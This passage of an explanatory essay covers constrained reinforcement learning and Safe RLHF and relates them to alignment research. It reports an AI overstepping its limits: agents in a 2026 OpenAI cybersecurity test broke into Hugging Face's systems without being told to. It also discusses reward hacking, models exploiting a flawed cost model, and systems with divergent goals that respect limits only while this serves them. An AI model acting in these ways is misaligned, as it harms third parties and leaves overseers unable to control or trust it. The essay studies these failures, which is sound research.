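The last few violations are hard to remove partly because the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) address this in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* by learning a function that predicts future violations, including from states that are currently safe. In an emergency-braking problem, their policy avoided violations from every state they tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. That is encouraging, but researchers can calculate the optimum for this problem, which they can't do for a crowded navigation course.

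### Separate labels for help and harm

In October 2023, a Peking University group that included some of the makers of Safety-Gymnasium applied constrained RL to language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model is the policy, and each episode is one response to one prompt.

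In an ordinary preference comparison, annotators have to weigh helpfulness and harm together. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful to the user but a refusal is less harmful, and a single preference doesn't show which of these the annotator had in mind.

Dai and colleagues therefore collected three kinds of judgement. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, a modest improvement on the 62% agreement when they gave one overall preference.

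The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. If it gives two responses scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%.

### A zero point for harm

The cost model works the same way on the harmlessness rankings, except that a higher score means a more harmful response. Rankings alone can't determine where to set the cost limit, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences between scores unchanged.

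The safety labels solve this problem. Let s be +1 for a response that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. If y₁ is the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, training minimises the average of

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

The first term trains the model to rank responses by harmfulness. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A score of zero therefore represents an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe. If a response scores +2, the model predicts an 88% probability that it is more harmful than the borderline one.

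On test data, the first cost model put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero. For the cost models in the next two rounds, the figure was about 85%, possibly because the researchers had by then added adversarial prompts.

### Adjusting the multiplier

Dai and colleagues used the Lagrangian method to combine the scores of the two models. The combined score for a response is

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

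Helpfulness and harm have equal weight when λ is 1, and harm has three-quarters of the weight when λ is 3. The algorithm uses a moving average of the cost to update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. A further penalty discourages the model from moving far from its version at the start of the round.

The researchers ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In each round they collected new responses and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

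On the paper's own evaluation set, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judgments, the model's Elo score rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would therefore win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

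This was a large improvement, but the result dates from 2023 and comes from a small model that initially gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts. The evaluation set included prompts written for the same 14 categories and some from the researchers' own attacks, and each test was a single exchange. The result is therefore weak evidence about much larger models, long conversations, or harms outside those categories.

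Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the results. The three highest weights and the two lowest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

Some fixed weight might still have worked. Fixed weights failed in the warehouse because the routes tied, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks such ties. With perfect training, a fixed weight close to the multiplier's final value should therefore give a similar model. The multiplier's main benefit is probably that it finds a good weight without a search and can change it during training. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Meta's Llama 2, and say its developers had to set such weights by hand.

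### When safe responses offset a harmful one

Dai and colleagues began with a hard constraint that every response to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. RL methods cannot easily guarantee this, so the researchers replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and nine responses have a cost of −1 while one has a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero, even though the cost model rates one response as almost certainly harmful.

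The limit was zero in the first round and −3 in the next two. These ten responses would fail at −3, but nine responses at −5 and one at +8 would pass because they average −3.7, so a lower limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Safe RLHF allows negative costs, which makes it more permissive than the usual constrained RL for robots, where costs are never negative. A clearly safe response has a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. The model could therefore give one user a dangerous answer and still satisfy its constraint, because of its harmless answers to other users' ordinary questions.

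Rectified Policy Optimization, a later algorithm, stops this by counting negative costs as zero before averaging. The ten responses then average 0.8 and fail. Under a limit of zero, a single response with a positive cost fails the whole set, which restores the original constraint as far as the cost model can measure it.

High-confidence constraints, from 2025, address a different weakness. Developers can measure average cost only on a sample of responses, which may look safer than the model is. These constraints therefore require an upper estimate of the average, with a margin for sampling error, to stay within the limit. This protects against an unlucky sample but does not prevent offsetting. Given a large enough sample, a model that gave nine responses at −1 for each one at +8 would pass at any confidence level.

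Another approach from 2025 replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on positive costs. Fixed weights gave poor results when they had to strike an exact balance, but a penalty meant to prevent all violations only has to be large enough. In the warehouse, any penalty above 6 keeps the robot on the slow route, which is correct under a hard constraint. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how large the penalty must be, and training may not find the best policy even with the right penalty.

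Work in 2026 has moved some of the adjustment to inference time, when the model is already answering users. An operator can make the model stricter or more permissive without retraining it, which is useful if a children's tutor and a chemistry laboratory need different limits.

These methods can only act on the harm that their cost model detects. With a cost model like those in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, even a perfectly enforced limit of zero would let through harmful responses that the cost model had scored as safe.

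## How the field relates to alignment research

A better algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can't correct a faulty cost model, and alignment research starts from problems like this. The two fields still share several problems and a fair number of people.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out five research problems and grouped them by cause. The grouping already reflects the division between safe reinforcement learning and alignment research. Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because doing so is quicker (a side effect), or it may find a way to collect its reward without cleaning at all (reward hacking). A third, scalable oversight, arises when an objective takes too many resources to check often. The other two are safe exploration and distributional shift (meeting conditions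 unlike those in training). In both, a system can cause harm even when its designer has specified the right objective.

Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, later co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. John Schulman, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had led the work on TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote CPO and the 2012 paper on exploration that a robot can undo. He also co-wrote a well-known alignment paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot must infer from a person's behaviour what that person wants. At Peking University, Ji and colleagues publish the code of Safety-Gymnasium under the name PKU-Alignment, and some of them helped develop Safe RLHF.

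### Two literatures

Academic surveys of AI safety include safe RL as part of it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two academic indexes in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. When they mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, safe RL was one of four clusters, alongside supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and a large group of papers about people and society. They describe the safe RL cluster as leaning towards mathematically well-defined problems, such as convergence and constraint satisfaction.

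They also sorted the papers by the type of risk each one addressed. Unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of eight types. The fourth was "lack of control enforcement", which includes systems whose goals differ from human preferences. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward.

That ranking is weak evidence of the relative size of the two communities. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers hold much of their debate, and included unreviewed papers only if they found them by following citations. These rules exclude much less safe RL work because its researchers mostly write for conferences and journals. Safety-Gymnasium, for example, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The references in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement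 Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) include work on sepsis treatment, network congestion and traffic lights. Alignment researchers responded to Safety Gym in a newsletter and in forum posts, with objections and replies in the comments.

The two fields also differ in funding and motives, though there is less evidence for this. The CPO paper acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, Siemens and Berkeley DeepDrive (a university programme on automated driving), which are ordinary funders of engineering research. Concern about existential risk motivates much alignment research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh link this concern to movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, and think the association puts off researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

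The clearest difference is in how success is measured. In Safety Gym, the designer writes the cost function, and researchers score the algorithm on the same cost signal it receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues released in 2017. Ray and colleagues explain that the agent in a gridworld receives a reward, but a hidden performance function determines whether it has done the task safely. An agent can therefore earn the maximum reward and still fail. Only one of the gridworlds is meant to measure safe exploration.

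### A limit on the wrong thing

In the warehouse example, the fast route earns 10 with a cost of 1 and the slow route earns 4 with a cost of 0. The robot might discover another route, through the packing area, that earns 9 and never takes it near a person but crushes a few boxes. The designer listed people jumping aside as a cost but did not think of boxes, so this route has a cost of 0.

With an average cost limit of 0.25, the best policy now takes the packing route three-quarters of the time and the fast route otherwise, for an expected return of 9.25. Under a hard constraint, the robot takes the packing route on every trip, for a return of 9. It crushes boxes in both cases, and tightening the constraint makes this worse because the robot then uses the packing route more often. A better algorithm doesn't help either, since a poor one might never have found the packing route.

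Criticism from within safe RL usually concerns how to add up the costs. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an average hides how the harm is spread over time. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which distinguishes a robot that brushes past an obstacle from one that stays in a forbidden area. This is an improvement for costs that somebody has listed, but the measure would still be zero for the crushed boxes, because nobody listed crushing them as a cost.

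Safe RL researchers usually take the cost function as given and ask whether the system meets the limit. Alignment researchers ask where the objective comes from and whether the system adopts it. A system can meet the limit without adopting the intended objective. Suppose the loading bay in the training warehouse always had a yellow door, and the robot learned to head for yellow doors. Its return and cost would match those of a robot that had learned to deliver parts to the bay. The difference would appear only in a warehouse with a yellow door somewhere else, and the robot might drive there without startling anyone. Even a complete and accurate list of costs would not reveal the mistake during training.

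### The critique and the reply

Ray and colleagues knew that many alignment researchers doubted the value of constrained RL, and they set out the objection that it is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The argument is that seemingly correct reward functions can produce unsafe behaviour, and constrained RL still needs a reward function as well as cost functions, which can be wrong in the same way.

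Many alignment researchers at the time tried to avoid handwritten safety rules, arguing that people forget to penalise some harms and accidentally encourage others. Some trained systems to learn the objective from human comparisons or demonstrations. Others gave the system a general preference for leaving its surroundings unchanged, which would protect objects without anyone having to list them.

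Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, because any technique for learning a reward function from people can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating costs from reward may make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks, and may make systems meet those requirements more reliably. They reason that a learning algorithm needs less data when it can use the structure of a problem, and that a division into "do"s and "don't"s is a useful structure for safety. For example, a reward function learned for assembling one product may be little help with a different one, but a cost function that penalizes hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building.

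The example is good but favourable, because many prohibitions depend on the task. "Do not cut skin" is right for a kitchen robot but wrong for a surgical one. The same paper raises a similar objection to defining safety as reversibility. Transfer also helps only with harms that somebody has taught the system to avoid. A cost function for hitting people moves easily to a new warehouse, but it still won't cover boxes. The experiments tested neither conjecture, since the costs in Safety Gym are all written by hand. The paper proposed learning costs from people and transferring them between tasks as later work.

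The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research edited by Rohin Shah, covered Safety Gym soon after its release. Flo, who wrote the summary, agreed that constraints might only shift the burden of correct specification from the reward to the cost. Flo was still "somewhat optimistic", because people often seem to think in terms of limits rather than exact trade-offs, and so may find limits easier to specify correctly. Flo also hoped that wider use of constrained RL would produce more concrete examples of the "nearest unblocked strategy" failure, in which a system barred from one harmful strategy takes the closest one that nobody has barred, as in the packing route.

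### How far learned costs answer the critique

Four years later, Safe RLHF confirmed the simplest part of the reply. Dai and colleagues learned a cost function from human judgments and used it to make a language model much less harmful. Annotators also agreed with one another a little more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which gives some support to the idea that separate requirements are easier to learn.

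The experiment doesn't test transfer, because the cost model was trained on responses to prompts and used on responses to similar prompts, with the same 14 categories of harm. A proper test would train a cost model on one kind of task, such as answering questions, and use it unchanged on another, such as operating a computer.

A learned cost model can also be wrong, and training tends to exploit its mistakes. Suppose a model can give ten responses to a dangerous request, of which eight are harmful and two are refusals. The cost model misses one harmful response and classifies the other nine responses correctly. Its accuracy is higher than that of the later cost models in Safe RLHF on their test data. But the constraint still allows the missed response along with the two refusals, and the reward model will probably score the detailed harmful answer above either refusal, so training pushes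 the model towards the one response that the cost model got wrong.

There is some evidence that the model in Safe RLHF did not learn to fool the cost model on a large scale. People judged the final responses, and a model that had merely done so would have scored badly with them. The researchers also collected new labels in every round, which gave them a chance to correct mistakes that the model had exploited in the previous round. That protection depends on people recognising the harm, so it would be weaker for a long piece of code with a subtle flaw than for instructions on committing a crime.

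Constraints can also guard against mistakes in the reward model. In RLHF, a higher score from the reward model goes with better human ratings only up to a point, after which further training raises the score while the ratings fall. This is known as over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied it in systems that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of the text. They found that the point at which a score stops being useful depends on how the reward models are correlated, so developers can't safely work it out for each model on its own.

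Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained RL to keep each reward model's score from going past its useful range, rather than maximising every score. Lagrange multipliers set the weights of the reward models and change them during training, so that training stops pushing a score up once it is high enough. This improved performance on their evaluation measure. It is probably the most direct use of safe RL's mathematics on a problem that alignment researchers had identified for themselves. But finding where each useful range ends still requires a measure of quality that researchers trust more than the reward models. Moskovitz and colleagues' method for finding these points automatically during a single training run also needs such a measure.

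### What alignment researchers made of safe exploration

Shah commented in the Alignment Newsletter that the Safety Gym setup could never reduce violations to zero without another source of information, such as an overseer who steps in. This point is close to García and Fernández's argument for outside knowledge.

In another comment, he said he was unsure how much any of this matters for safety in the long term, because he usually worries about an AI system "plotting against us (because it has different goals than we do)", rather than one that doesn't know what people want it to avoid. A cost signal gives a system information it lacks, but a system with different goals might already understand the signal and respect the limit only while that served its purposes.

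In *Exploring safe exploration*, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried to work out what the field was studying. He rejected the description of safe exploration as avoiding "accidental mistakes". If an accident is any failure the engineer did not intend, the phrase covers most of AI safety, but if it is a failure the system itself did not intend, a system that avoids accidents is simply more capable.

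Hubinger proposed a narrower definition of safe exploration, based on two kinds of exploration. A robot that looks round a corner to see whether an aisle is clear may earn more reward on the same trip, so ordinary training already encourages this. A robot that tries an unfamiliar aisle to improve later trips may lose reward now, so the designer has to give it an incentive to do so. Hubinger defines safe exploration research as work on improving this second kind, which can be disastrous when a real car learns by crashing.

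Shah replied in the comments that he had only been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term, and that alignment researchers should avoid giving it a different meaning. He agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for very powerful systems. But it makes sense for engineers who want to train a self-driving car without a single collision and can use their own knowledge to guide the training. The warning about terms was reasonable. Machine learning researchers use "safe exploration" for problems such as keeping a simulated robot from bumping into vases, while *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online post about AI systems that accept correction, counts launching a nuclear war and removing the oxygen from the atmosphere as failures of safe exploration.

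On constraints, Hubinger took almost the opposite view to Ray and colleagues, who had proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration. He regarded the constraints as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently", so he saw constrained RL as mostly a matter of outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that matches what people want. He accepted that it also concerns exploration to the extent that it limits what the system tries during training. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because choosing what to count as a cost is a problem of specification, while staying within the limit during learning is a problem of exploration. Safety Gym measures only how well an algorithm stays within the limit.

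Hubinger's larger worry was about systems that have acquired goals of their own. Such a system has a reason to explore in ways that help it pursue its current goal, but no reason to explore in ways that would reveal the goal to be wrong. In a new warehouse, the robot that learned to head for yellow doors will look for the quickest way to a yellow door, but it won't test whether people wanted it to reach the door or the loading bay. Better exploration could make matters worse by making the robot more competent at the wrong task. A cost limit doesn't make a system explore in ways that help people correct it, and Hubinger thought researchers would need some further method to do that.

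Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, largely agreed but expected the boundary between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without one. The two kinds of exploration would then merge. Aray also expected a smooth range from wanted to unwanted behaviour instead of a sharp line around accidents. For example, engineers would like to keep a robot arm from crashing into a table and from moving in ways that wear out its joints, but only the crash is an accident. Aray thought that, for now, methods that learn from less experience are probably also safer, because agents trained with current methods have to hit a wall millions of times before they learn to avoid it.

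### Containment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. By October, OpenAI had decided to end internet access while training its most advanced models, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

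OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company's reason is that developers cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage.

Ray and colleagues had expected the limits of simulators to push training into the real world, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentioned "internet-based tasks" as well as robotics. Training did reach the live internet, but OpenAI's response to the incidents seems closer to SB-TRPO's assumption that training happens where people can contain any violations than to the hope that systems would learn safely in the real world. This containment has to work whether or not the system has learned to respect a cost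 limit.
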